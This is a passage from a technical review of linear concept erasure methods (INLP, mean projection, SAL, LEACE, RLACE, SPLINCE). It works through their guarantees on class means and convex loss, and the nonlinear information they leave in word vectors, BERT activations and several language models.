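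A probe trained to predict a concept may also learn to use other features that correlate with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when a linear probe could predict the concept perfectly from the concept's own features alone.

The proof assumes that the activation has separate coordinates for the concept and for the network's main task, and that the probe maximises the margin, its distance to the nearest training examples. A "clean" probe uses only the concept coordinates. Tilting its weight vector slightly towards the task coordinates, without changing its length, multiplies the clean weights by a factor α just below 1 and allows the task coordinates a weight of √(1 − α²).

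When α = 0.99, reducing the clean weights by 1% allows a weight of 0.141 on the task coordinates. Suppose the nearest examples lie at distance 1 from the clean boundary, and the task coordinates favour the correct label by 0.2 in each of them. Their new distance is 0.99 + 0.141 × 0.2 = 1.018. Examples further away can move slightly closer without becoming the nearest, so a small enough tilt always increases the margin, and the task coordinates need to agree with the concept only on the nearest examples.

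The following example shows how this affects INLP. Let the first coordinate represent profession and the second gender, and let a profession classifier use only the sign of the first. The examples nearest the gender boundary are (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). All the others have a profession coordinate of 0.5 or −0.5 and a gender coordinate of 2 or −2. The gender coordinate alone separates the two genders with a margin of 1, but a probe in the direction (1, 2) separates them with a margin of 1.12, so training selects the tilted direction.

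Projecting out the gender classifier's direction replaces the profession coordinate t with 0.8t − 0.4g, where g is the gender coordinate. Two people with the same profession coordinate of 0.5 but gender coordinates of 2 and −2 now get −0.4 and 1.2. The occupation classifier treated them alike before the edit, but now treats them differently because of their gender coordinates, even though the edit was meant to remove gender.

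Kumar and colleagues call this mixing, and they prove that later rounds cannot undo it because a projection that deletes a direction has no inverse. In the less likely case that the probe uses only task features, the first round damages those and leaves the concept's features intact. Kumar and colleagues also show that each round with a new direction shortens any activation that has a component along it, so enough rounds reduce the activations to zero.

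To test these predictions, they trained task classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP on the activations. An ideal edit would have left task accuracy unchanged. In one task, the classifier decided whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated in the data used for INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

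In a fourth, artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually dropped to 50% whether or not the two were correlated, but sooner when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a version where the labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall in the seventh round. By then, changing the sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

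These results are a serious problem for experiments that use INLP to find out what a network relies on. Even a clean classifier, which does not use the concept, loses accuracy after the edit, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it does. Deleting random directions is not an adequate control, because random directions are not tilted toward the task's features as the probe's direction is.

The results are less conclusive about INLP as a way to hide information. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only the features that the concept causes, whereas guardedness also requires removing task features that predict the concept. Some loss of task information is therefore unavoidable when the task and the concept are correlated. This does not explain the mixing or the collapse on uncorrelated data. Freezing the classifier may also exaggerate the harm, since Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the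 last layer after the edit.

Their own experiments nevertheless show a similar drop in accuracy with retraining. They classified tweets as happy or sad and used INLP to remove information about whether the author wrote in African American English or Standard American English. When the two dialects were equally common in both classes, accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of sad tweets were in Standard American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Part of that fall is intended, because the original classifier could use dialect to predict sentiment. But 67% is well below the 76% reached before INLP when the dialects were equally common in both classes, so INLP had probably removed information about sentiment as well.

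Choosing the number of rounds gives some control over this loss of accuracy. In the 80% condition, accuracy changed little over the first 180 rounds, while the disparity between the dialects shrank considerably. With further rounds, both accuracy and the disparity fell more sharply.

### Does INLP preserve the rest of the activation?

Ravfogel and colleagues offer two arguments that INLP does little harm. The first is a bound on how much each round changes the distance between two activations x and x′. For a unit direction w,

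‖Px − Px′‖² = ‖x − x′‖² − (w·x − w·x′)².

Projecting out w can therefore shrink the distance between x and x′ by at most |w·x − w·x′|, the difference between their components along w. For example, two words with equal components along a gender direction stay the same distance apart when that direction is removed.

The bound is correct for a single round. Over many rounds with perpendicular directions, the squared differences they remove add up. If two of BERT's activations differ equally in all 768 directions, deleting 360 of them shrinks the distance by 27%. The bound also treats everything along w as gender information, but Kumar and colleagues show that a probe's direction can include other features.

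The second argument is that the edited GloVe vectors agreed better with human judgement. The SimLex-999 test measures the correlation between the similarity of word vectors and people's ratings of how similar the words are. The score rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds, and scores on three other tests rose by 0.044 to 0.104. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising, since a projection can only remove information. They suggested that many words have a large gender component that is irrelevant to how similar people judge them to be.

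Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this explanation. They found that most of the increase came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when linear classifiers were already close to chance level. They then replaced INLP's later rounds with random projections and repeated this 500 times. Eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections gave an average SimLex score of 0.486, almost the same as the full 35 rounds. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave 0.478. Even 35 random projections, with no attempt to remove gender, raised the score to 0.447, achieving nearly two thirds of INLP's gain.

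The improvement therefore comes mostly from having fewer dimensions, and it is not evidence that INLP leaves unrelated information intact. Changes in the words' nearest neighbours suggest that INLP alters some of it. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three closest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words before and after each edit. INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbours, while a single mean projection changed 8.

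## Can one projection remove everything a linear probe can use?

One projection can remove everything that a linear probe could use to lower a convex loss. It does so exactly when it makes all the class means equal, and with two labels this only requires removing the direction of the difference between the means. Ravfogel and colleagues were right that projecting out one classifier's direction is not enough for linear guardedness, but projecting out the mean difference is enough in the two-label case. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, so a linear classifier can sometimes still beat chance by a wide margin even when the class means are equal.

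### Linear guardedness means equal class means

Belrose and colleagues prove that a concept is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

Suppose first that every class mean equals the overall mean μ. A linear predictor outputs b + Mx for an activation x, where M holds its weights and b is a constant, so its average output within each class is b + Mμ. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that average output. The predictor therefore does no better than one that ignores the activation and always outputs b + Mμ.

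For the other half, take two labels coded as Z = 1 and Z = 0, and let p be the share of examples with Z = 1. The best constant guess gives every example a probability of p. Now move the predictor's weights slightly away from zero. The expected log loss changes at the rate

E[(p − Z)x] = −Cov(x, Z).

If this covariance is not zero, a small step of the weights along Cov(x, Z) lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess, so the concept is not guarded. Guardedness therefore requires zero covariance. With μ₁ and μ₀ as the class means and δ as their difference,

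Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) = p(1 − p)δ,

which is zero only when the two means coincide. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for any number of labels.

The formula also explains why so many different directions predict a concept. The output of a probe with weights w has covariance p(1 − p)(w·δ) with the label. In a space of 300 dimensions, almost every w has some component along δ, so almost every direction is slightly predictive. Each direction covaries with the label only through δ, so deleting δ brings the covariance to zero for all of them at once, including the many directions that INLP's early results suggested were needed to capture gender.

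### Which directions must the projection delete?

With k labels, code each label as a list of k zeros and ones, with a single one in the position of the correct label. The *cross-covariance matrix* Σ_XZ lists the covariance of every coordinate of the activation with every position in this list. If p_j is the share of examples with label j and μ_j is their mean activation, column j of the matrix is

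p_j(μ_j − μ).

All the columns are zero exactly when all the class means coincide. An affine edit, which multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b, changes the cross-covariance to

Cov(Px + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

The edit therefore makes the concept linearly guarded if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0, which means that the nullspace of P contains every column of Σ_XZ. The constant b does not affect this condition.

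The columns of Σ_XZ add up to zero, because the class means, weighted by their shares, average to μ. At most k − 1 columns are therefore independent, so one projection that deletes at most k − 1 directions is enough. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) uses this bound to limit how many dimensions its edits remove from document vectors. Fewer directions can be enough. For example, if three class means lie on one line, deleting that line's direction makes all three equal. To succeed, any affine edit must delete at least as many directions as Σ_XZ has independent columns.

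This condition determines which directions the projection must remove, but not where it maps the activations. Mean projection, spectral attribute removal and LEACE can all satisfy it by removing the same subspace.

### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced as a replacement for INLP, deletes δ orthogonally:

P = I − δδᵀ/(δᵀδ).

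Projecting out the differences between class means requires only the average of each class, so there is no classifier to train. For k classes, the method removes k − 1 differences. These are generally not perpendicular, so the code has to remove their whole span at once or recompute the later differences after each projection.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) presents spectral attribute removal (SAL), which applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix of the activations and labels. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in activation space and ranks them by how strongly they covary with the labels. SAL then deletes the top few with one orthogonal projection. The user can set how many to delete with a threshold, stopping the count once the strongest direction's covariance with the labels exceeds the next one's by a chosen factor.

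If that threshold excludes any direction with nonzero covariance from deletion, some linear information survives. Belrose and colleagues show that SAL guarantees linear guardedness when it deletes every such direction, and that for two labels it is then the same as mean projection. This assumes that the activations are centred (the overall mean has been subtracted). SAL's published formula averages the products of activations and labels without centring them. On uncentred data with two labels, the columns of the resulting matrix point along the two class means, so SAL must delete two directions to remove δ. This may be why Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that SAL generally needs two projections.

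A recent variant, H-SAL, needs no labels for the protected attribute. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) replaces the labels with vectors computed from people's descriptions of themselves, and deletes the directions in which the activations covary most with those vectors. The limit of k − 1 directions applies to a concept with k labels but not to a rich description, so the user has to decide how many directions to delete. In one language model, the covariance declined gradually from one direction to the next, with no sharp drop to mark a cutoff.

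### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) looks for the affine edit that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance between x and its edited version, while satisfying PΣ_XZ = 0. Belrose and colleagues show that the answer is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here W is a *whitening* matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' overall covariance matrix Σ_XX. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula amounts to three steps:

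1. Whiten. Subtract the mean and multiply by W, so that the activations have variance one in every direction and no correlations between directions.
2. Project. Delete the subspace in which the whitened activations covary with the label.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by W⁺ and add the mean back, which restores the original scale and correlations in what remains.

Whitening makes the edit minimal because two weighted sums of whitened coordinates are uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are orthogonal. LEACE replaces each coordinate of the activation with the closest weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the label. An orthogonal projection of the coordinate's weight vector in whitened space gives this sum. LEACE solves this problem separately for each coordinate, so the result is optimal regardless of the coordinates' relative importance.

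LEACE is idempotent but usually not orthogonal. In a small example from Belrose and colleagues, this lets it remove the label while changing the activations less than an orthogonal projection would. Let the first coordinate x₁ and the label Z each be +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and let the second coordinate be x₂ = x₁ + Z. Only the second coordinate covaries with the label. The orthogonal projection sets it to zero, which is a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with x₁, the part of x₂ unrelated to the label, which is a mean squared change of 1.

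For two labels the LEACE matrix has a simpler form, which *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) writes as the identity minus a product of two vectors:

P = I − δqᵀ, where q = Σ_XX⁻¹δ/(δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹δ).

The vector q determines how much to subtract from each activation, and δ is the direction of the subtraction. Since qᵀδ = 1, the matrix sends δ to zero. Mean projection and SAL on centred data have the same nullspace, according to the same work.

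The covariance matrix only affects how far the points move, so errors in estimating it do not weaken the erasure on the data used for fitting. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) relied on this when it used LEACE to delete a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent, adding a small amount to the diagonal of the covariance matrix for numerical stability. The largest remaining cross-covariance on the training galaxies was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero up to rounding error. Because spatial extent is a number, not a class, the guarantee covers only squared error. For any of these methods, erasure on the fitting data does not guarantee erasure on unseen data.

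### The two-Gaussian example, continued

In the earlier example, the class means differed by δ = (2, 1), the coordinates had variances 4 and 1 within each class, and the best linear probe had weights w = (0.5, 1). Projecting out w left a mean difference of (1.2, −0.6), so a new probe could still reach 64% accuracy.

LEACE can be worked out here by hand. Whitening with the variances within each class divides the first coordinate by 2 and turns δ into (1, 1). The projection that deletes the direction (1, 1) has ½ on its diagonal and −½ elsewhere. Multiplying the first coordinate by 2 again gives

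P = [[0.5, −1], [−0.25, 0.5]],

where the inner brackets are the rows. The formula strictly calls for the overall covariance, which also includes the spread caused by the distance between the class means. In this example that extra spread only rescales Σ_XX⁻¹δ, so P comes out the same.

Applying P to δ gives (1 − 1, −0.5 + 0.5) = (0, 0), so the class means now coincide. Every output lies on a line in the direction (2, −1), which is the line on which the first INLP step also placed the points. The two edits differ in the route they take to it. With activations measured from the overall mean, they are

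- INLP's first step: x − w(w·x)/(w·w)
- Mean projection: x − δ(δ·x)/(δ·δ)
- LEACE: x − δ(w·x)/(w·δ)

The probe's weights determine how much LEACE subtracts, and the difference between the class means determines the direction. One class mean is at (1, 0.5) relative to the centre. INLP subtracts (0.4, 0.8) from it and leaves (0.6, −0.3), whereas LEACE subtracts (1, 0.5) and leaves (0, 0).

| Edit | Remaining mean difference | Mean squared edit |
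|---|---|---|
| First INLP step | (1.2, −0.6) | 2.40 |
| Mean projection | (0, 0) | 4.65 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 3.75 |

INLP's first step moves the points least because it takes each one to the line by the shortest path, but it leaves the concept detectable. Mean projection and LEACE both remove all linear information, so a new linear probe scores 50% after either edit. LEACE moves the points 19% less than mean projection does and keeps 2.50 of the original total variance of 6.25, compared with 1.60 for mean projection. A nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one in this example, because the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances and become identical once their means match. Real activations may not meet these conditions, so a nonlinear probe might still detect the concept in them.

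Mean projection and LEACE agree when the activations are centred and δ is an eigenvector of their covariance matrix. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves a special case, in which the activations are already centred and whitened. The paper studies steering, which changes a generative model's behaviour by editing its activations along a mean difference. Engineers who project out such a direction to suppress a behaviour are performing mean projection, so they make a larger edit than necessary whenever δ is not an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

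### What the oblique angle costs

An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, but an oblique one can. In the example, LEACE turns (1, −2) into (2.5, −1.25), which is 25% longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, this lengthening made the activations at certain layers of some models grow until the computation failed.

To fix this, they mixed the two kinds of projection, using αP + (1 − α)Q_SAL, where Q_SAL is the orthogonal SAL projection and α lies between 0 and 1. The mixture still satisfies the condition for linear guardedness, because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero. It is also idempotent. P and Q_SAL have the same nullspace, so PQ_SAL = P and Q_SAL P = Q_SAL, and expanding the square of the mixture with these identities gives the mixture back.

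The same experiment shows that the size of the edit matters. Belrose and colleagues deleted part of speech from the input to every layer of seven models and measured how well they predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.69 before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE, 3.24 after SAL, and 0.69 after the deletion of random subspaces of the same dimension. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models. Since both methods delete the same linear information about part of speech, a researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on it.

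LEACE's own figures may still include damage beyond the removal of the concept. Three of the four Pythia models, developed by the research group EleutherAI, scored worse after LEACE than a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

An even smaller edit is possible if each activation's label is known during the edit. EleutherAI calls this version Oracle LEACE. With two labels, it shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. In the two-Gaussian example, the mean squared edit would be 1.25, a third of LEACE's. Oracle LEACE is not a projection of the activation, because it moves two identical activations in different directions if their labels differ. It suits experiments on labelled text better than a deployed system that has to hide an unknown label.

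### Finding the direction by competition

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which predates the proof of the equal-means theorem, treats the search for a direction as a two-player game. One player chooses a linear predictor's weights to minimise its loss, and the other chooses an orthogonal projection of fixed rank to maximise that loss. INLP repeatedly solves only the first player's problem and projects out each direction it finds.

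For linear regression, they found an exact solution. The best direction to delete is Xᵀy, which is the covariance between the activations and the target when the data are centred. INLP's first round deletes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the weights of the best regression. These two directions are δ and w in the example, and the proof that INLP removes more dimensions than necessary uses the difference between them.

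For classification they had no exact solution, so they developed an approximate method, RLACE. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE enlarges the set to include all such averages, then alternates between improving the predictor and improving the projection by gradient steps. Belrose and colleagues' theorem later made this search unnecessary for two labels, because deleting δ already raises every convex loss to that of the best constant guess.

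RLACE gave early evidence that one direction is enough. On the GloVe vectors, deleting one direction lowered a linear gender classifier's accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not lowered it to chance after deleting 20. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues derived from hand-picked word pairs. Deleting up to ten of them had no significant effect on the classifier.

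They then applied RLACE to photographs of faces, treating the brightness of 2,500 pixels as the activation. For each of six concepts, including glasses, smiles and beards, removing one direction brought a linear classifier within one percentage point of chance. After they removed "glasses", every face appeared to wear a faint pair of dark glasses. An eraser can therefore work by adding a feature to every example as well as by removing it, since either way the feature no longer distinguishes the classes.

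### Results on biographies and word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP and RLACE on the Bias in Bios dataset. They reduced BERT's activations to 300 dimensions, deleted gender, and retrained the layer that predicts professions. The table's last column gives the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly. Chance accuracy for predicting gender was 53.5%.

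| Edit | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 |

Removing INLP's first direction removed almost no gender information. Removing a hundred INLP directions hid gender but lowered profession accuracy by seven points. Removing one RLACE direction hid gender just as well and lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 points. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained BERT itself to make a gender classifier fail. That classifier's accuracy ended near chance, but new linear classifiers still recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

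Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same dataset. Of the methods they compared, only LEACE reached chance level exactly with a small edit. RLACE came close, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster because it needs no gradient steps. A profession classifier fitted before the edit fell from 79.3% to 77.3% accuracy, and the gap between men and women shrank from 19.8 to 8.4 points. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 15.8 points. Equalizing the overall class means therefore does not guarantee equal treatment within each profession, and a retrained classifier can bring back much of the disparity even when the activations contain no linear information about gender overall.

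Mean projection also compares well with INLP. For the word vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on male-biased and female-biased words to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach that level. With neutral words as a third class, deleting two mean differences reduced accuracy to 34.2% (chance is 33.3%), while INLP needed 12 rounds to reach 34.9%. Mean projection also did less damage to the neighbourhoods of 22 given names, replacing 24 of their 66 closest neighbours. Of those replacements, 14 were other given names. INLP replaced 56 neighbours, and 46 of the replacements were not regularly spelled names.

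The biography results were more mixed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate mean difference for each of the 28 occupations, to match INLP's training on one occupation at a time. On BERT's activations, profession accuracy was 75.2% after mean projection and 74.7% after 300 rounds of INLP, but INLP reduced the gap between men and women by 64%, compared with 52% for mean projection. On simple word counts, mean projection reduced the gap by 99% and INLP by 35%. Mean projection's advantage is therefore that it achieves similar results with far fewer deletions, although it does not always produce the fairer classifier.

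### Keeping what the task needs

LEACE makes the smallest edit to the activation as a whole, but a small edit can still damage the part that a particular task uses. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced SPLINCE to prevent this. It adds a second condition to the one for guardedness. If Σ_XY is the cross-covariance between the activations and a task label such as profession, SPLINCE requires

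PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The projection's nullspace must still contain the cross-covariance between the activations and the concept, and the subspace it projects onto must contain the cross-covariance between the activations and the task. Holstege and colleagues prove that exactly one of the projections meeting both conditions changes the activations the least.

In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the activations' covariance with the task label points along (1, 0). LEACE turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.25), which weakens and rotates the task's signal. SPLINCE uses the matrix [[1, −2], [0, 0]], which still sends δ to zero but leaves (1, 0) unchanged. Its mean squared edit is larger, at 6.25 compared with 3.75 for LEACE. If the task's covariance pointed along δ, no matrix could both send δ to zero and leave the task's covariance unchanged.

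Both matrices in this example have the same nullspace, so they destroy the same information. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights could make the same predictions after either edit. SPLINCE should therefore help most when the classifier stays fixed or when its training penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier methods on Bias in Bios and Winobias, which tests whether models rely on gender stereotypes to interpret pronouns.

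### Convex loss is not accuracy

Accounts of LEACE sometimes overstate its guarantee. *MANCE* (2026), which uses LEACE as a first step, states that no linear classifier can exceed majority-class accuracy after LEACE is applied. The earlier example of a square with matching labels on opposite corners shows that the theorem does not imply this.

Both classes in that square have their mean at (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. The rule that picks label A when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 is still right 75% of the time.

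A linear score can classify 75% of points correctly and still do no better than a constant score under the hinge loss, the convex penalty that support vector machines minimise. Label A (y = 1) is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and label B (y = −1) is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The hinge loss for a score s is max(0, 1 − ys). The score s = x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at both B points, so the loss at these three points is 0. At (−1, −1) the score is −3 and the loss is 4. The average loss is 1, the same as for a constant score of zero, because the large loss at one point offsets the gains at the other three.

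This affects fairness too. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to a form of *statistical parity*, in which every linear predictor gives each class the same average output. But equal average scores do not imply equal rates of acceptance. In the example, the score averages −1 for both classes, yet a recruiter who accepted everyone with a positive score would accept half of one class and none of the other.

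Outliers can make the discrepancy much larger. Suppose activations have one coordinate, every example of class B is at 0, and class A has 99% of its examples at 1 and 1% at −99. Both means are zero, so the concept is linearly guarded. But if the classes are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 99.5% of the examples correctly. He et al. make a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The AUROC in this example is 99%.

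Haghighatkhah and colleagues noted that mean projection is sensitive to outliers and proposed instead removing the direction between the classes' *Tukey medians*. A Tukey median is a point chosen to maximise the smallest number of examples that any flat boundary through it leaves on one side, which limits the influence of a few extreme points. They prove that after this projection, every linear classifier makes at least n/(d + 1) mistakes, where n is the number of examples in the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions.

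For 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, this guarantees only 25 mistakes among 15,000 words. The guarantee can't be improved much in general, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues show that for some datasets no single direction can force more than a small multiple of n/d mistakes. Tukey medians are also very slow to compute in many dimensions, so the researchers recommend mean projection in practice. On their word vectors, mean projection brought a linear probe within one percentage point of chance, but no choice of a single direction can guarantee that for every dataset.

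## What can a nonlinear probe still recover?

A nonlinear probe can often recover much of a concept that linear probes no longer detect. Linear guardedness only requires the classes to have equal means, so the classes can still differ in how widely their activations spread, how the coordinates correlate and the shape of their distributions. In 13 language models, a small neural network still beat chance by an average of 18.6 percentage points after LEACE. More information may remain, because a better probe could find what this one missed.

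### Equal means, unequal variances

Suppose an edit leaves one coordinate, x, and two classes are equally common. In both classes x follows a normal distribution with mean zero, but its variance is 1 in class A and 9 in class B, so the values in class B spread three times as widely.

The class means are equal, so the concept is already linearly guarded, and LEACE and mean projection would leave x unchanged. Yet a value far from zero is much more likely to come from class B. The two densities are equal where

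exp(−x²/2) = ⅓ exp(−x²/18),

which gives x² = (9/4) ln 3 ≈ 2.47, or a distance from zero of about 1.57. A probe that picks A below this distance and B above it is right for 88% of class A and 60% of class B, or 74% overall. No other rule does better, because this one always picks the class with the higher density.

A linear classifier can only pick B on one side of a threshold. The best one here picks B when x is above 1.57 and is right 62% of the time. It can beat 50% because linear guardedness does not limit accuracy, as in the square with matching labels on opposite corners. The nonlinear rule's leakage is 24 points, twice the linear rule's 12.

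A neural network with two ReLU units can apply the nonlinear rule. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so if one unit receives x and the other receives −x, their outputs add up to the distance of x from zero.

A linear probe could apply the same rule if x² were added as an extra coordinate, because the average of x² is 1 in class A and 9 in class B. More generally, a probe that applies a fixed set of functions to the activation and then takes a weighted sum is a linear probe on the functions' outputs. The equal-means theorem applies to those outputs too, so the probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average of at least one function differs between the classes. LEACE equalises only the averages of the original coordinates, while statistical independence requires every function to have the same average in both classes.

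### Correlations, shapes and small differences

Classes can also differ in how their coordinates vary together. Suppose two normally distributed coordinates each have mean zero and variance one in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 in class A and −0.8 in class B. Even a nonlinear probe can't distinguish the classes from either coordinate alone. But the product of the two coordinates is usually positive in A and negative in B, so a probe that uses its sign is about 80% accurate. The square is the extreme case, with correlations of 1 and −1.

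Rotating the axes turns this into a difference in variance. Along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the variance is 1.8 in class A and 0.2 in class B, and along (1, −1)/√2 the variances are swapped. The general method for finding such directions is to subtract one class's covariance matrix from the other's and take the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. An orthogonal projection can delete those directions, but it also deletes everything else that varies along them, so deleting both diagonals in this example leaves nothing.

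Equal covariances do not guarantee erasure either. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability in class A. In class B, x is 0 with probability 3/4, and 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean zero and variance one, yet a probe that uses the distance from zero can classify every example correctly.

Small differences also add up across coordinates. If a normally distributed coordinate has variance 1 in class A and 1.2 in class B, the best possible probe on that coordinate is only 52% accurate. With 300 such independent coordinates, the sum of their squares averages 300 in class A and 360 in class B, with standard deviations of about 24 and 29. A threshold between the two averages classifies about 87% of examples correctly, and deleting two of the 300 coordinates would barely change that accuracy. A projection that deletes only a few directions can therefore remove this kind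 of information only if those directions hold most of it.

### Gender in word vectors after INLP

Ravfogel and colleagues found nonlinear leakage in 2020, in the GloVe vectors on which they first tested INLP. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear classifiers were at chance, but a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units still distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 85.0% accuracy. The researchers expected this because they had designed INLP to stop linear classifiers, and they warned that it does not protect attributes from nonlinear ones.

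A footnote reports that a support vector machine with an RBF kernel did no better than chance on the same vectors. Gonen and Goldberg had used this type of classifier to expose the gender information that survived the edit by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Anyone who ran only that test after INLP would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

Ravfogel and colleagues do not explain why the support vector machine failed. One possible cause is the width of its kernel, which the user sets by choosing γ. The kernel measures the similarity of two points as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). If 300 uncorrelated coordinates each have variance one, the squared distance between two points is typically about 600. With γ = 1, their similarity is exp(−600), which is effectively zero, so no new word resembles any training word and the classifier gives every new word the same label. With γ = 1/300, the similarity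 is about 0.14, so nearby training words can influence the label. A poor choice of γ can therefore produce chance accuracy even when the information is present.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) edited activations with a four-layer neural network. Neural-network probes then scored at chance, but an RBF-kernel support vector machine reached about 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions and trained new neural-network probes, these did about as well as the support vector machine. The information was still in the edited activations, but the first probes had failed because they were hard to train on them.

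Neither type of probe is therefore reliably the stronger one.

### Thirteen language models

*MANCE* reports larger-scale measurements of what linear erasers leave behind. The researchers took activations from halfway through 13 language models in the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from each model's activations: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of a biography's subject, and the safety of a response. Each of the 39 model-concept pairs used 12,000 examples, including 7,200 for training and 2,400 for testing. After each edit, the researchers trained a new two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units to predict the concept.

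An eraser could make this probe fail by destroying the whole activation. To prevent that, the comparison uses a damage budget, which is the maximum drop in accuracy allowed on another label, in percentage points. The other label is profession when the erased concept is gender, helpfulness when it is safety, and the preferred answer when it is sycophancy.

With a budget of five points, mean leakage was 18.6 points after LEACE and 13.7 after INLP. Another method follows LEACE with a projection that deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. This lowered mean leakage to 8.9 points across the 38 combinations that stayed within the budget. The probe came within half a point of chance in 5 of 39 combinations after LEACE, 8 of 39 after INLP and 16 of 38 after LEACE with the added projection.

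The figure for INLP is probably slightly too low, because INLP produces a new edit in every round and the figure comes from the round with the least leakage on the test examples. INLP's advantage over LEACE is still plausible, because it deletes many more directions, which can also remove differences in variance.

The averages hide large differences between concepts. The table gives the probe's mean accuracy over all 13 models, without a damage budget.

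| Concept | Chance level | After LEACE | After LEACE and the covariance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

LEACE alone left an average of 13.3 points for sycophancy, although *MANCE* describes that concept as already solved by linear erasers. In Mistral 7B it left 37 points, while INLP left 0.3. Adding the covariance step to LEACE brought the probe to chance in 12 of the 13 models. Both steps are affine, so a single affine edit that deletes about three directions can defeat this nonlinear probe. A linear edit can therefore hide some concepts from some nonlinear probes if it deletes the right directions.

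Gender leaked the most after the covariance step, at 14.8 points on average, and the probe beat chance on it in every model. Before that step, safety leaked slightly more than gender, at 22.2 points compared with 20.4. The covariance step lowered the probe's accuracy on safety to chance in four models, but only from 82.5% to 81.1% in Mistral 7B.

The researchers regard any covariance differences beyond the first two directions as noise. They report that deleting a third direction did not lower leakage and began to damage the other labels. But the probe still recovered gender, so the classes must differ in some other way. The classes may differ slightly in many directions, as in the example with 300 coordinates, or their distributions may differ in shape.

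Leakage was lower for images. The researchers erased 40 facial attributes, one at a time, from the CLIP image model's activations for photographs of celebrities. The five-point budget was the same, but was now measured on the five attributes least correlated with the erased one. Mean leakage was 6.4 points after LEACE, 5.5 after INLP and 5.1 after LEACE with the covariance step.

These figures are hard to compare with those for language models because each probe had only 1,200 training images. When few faces have an attribute, always answering "no" is also very accurate, so a probe can do only slightly better.

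### Other datasets and longer training

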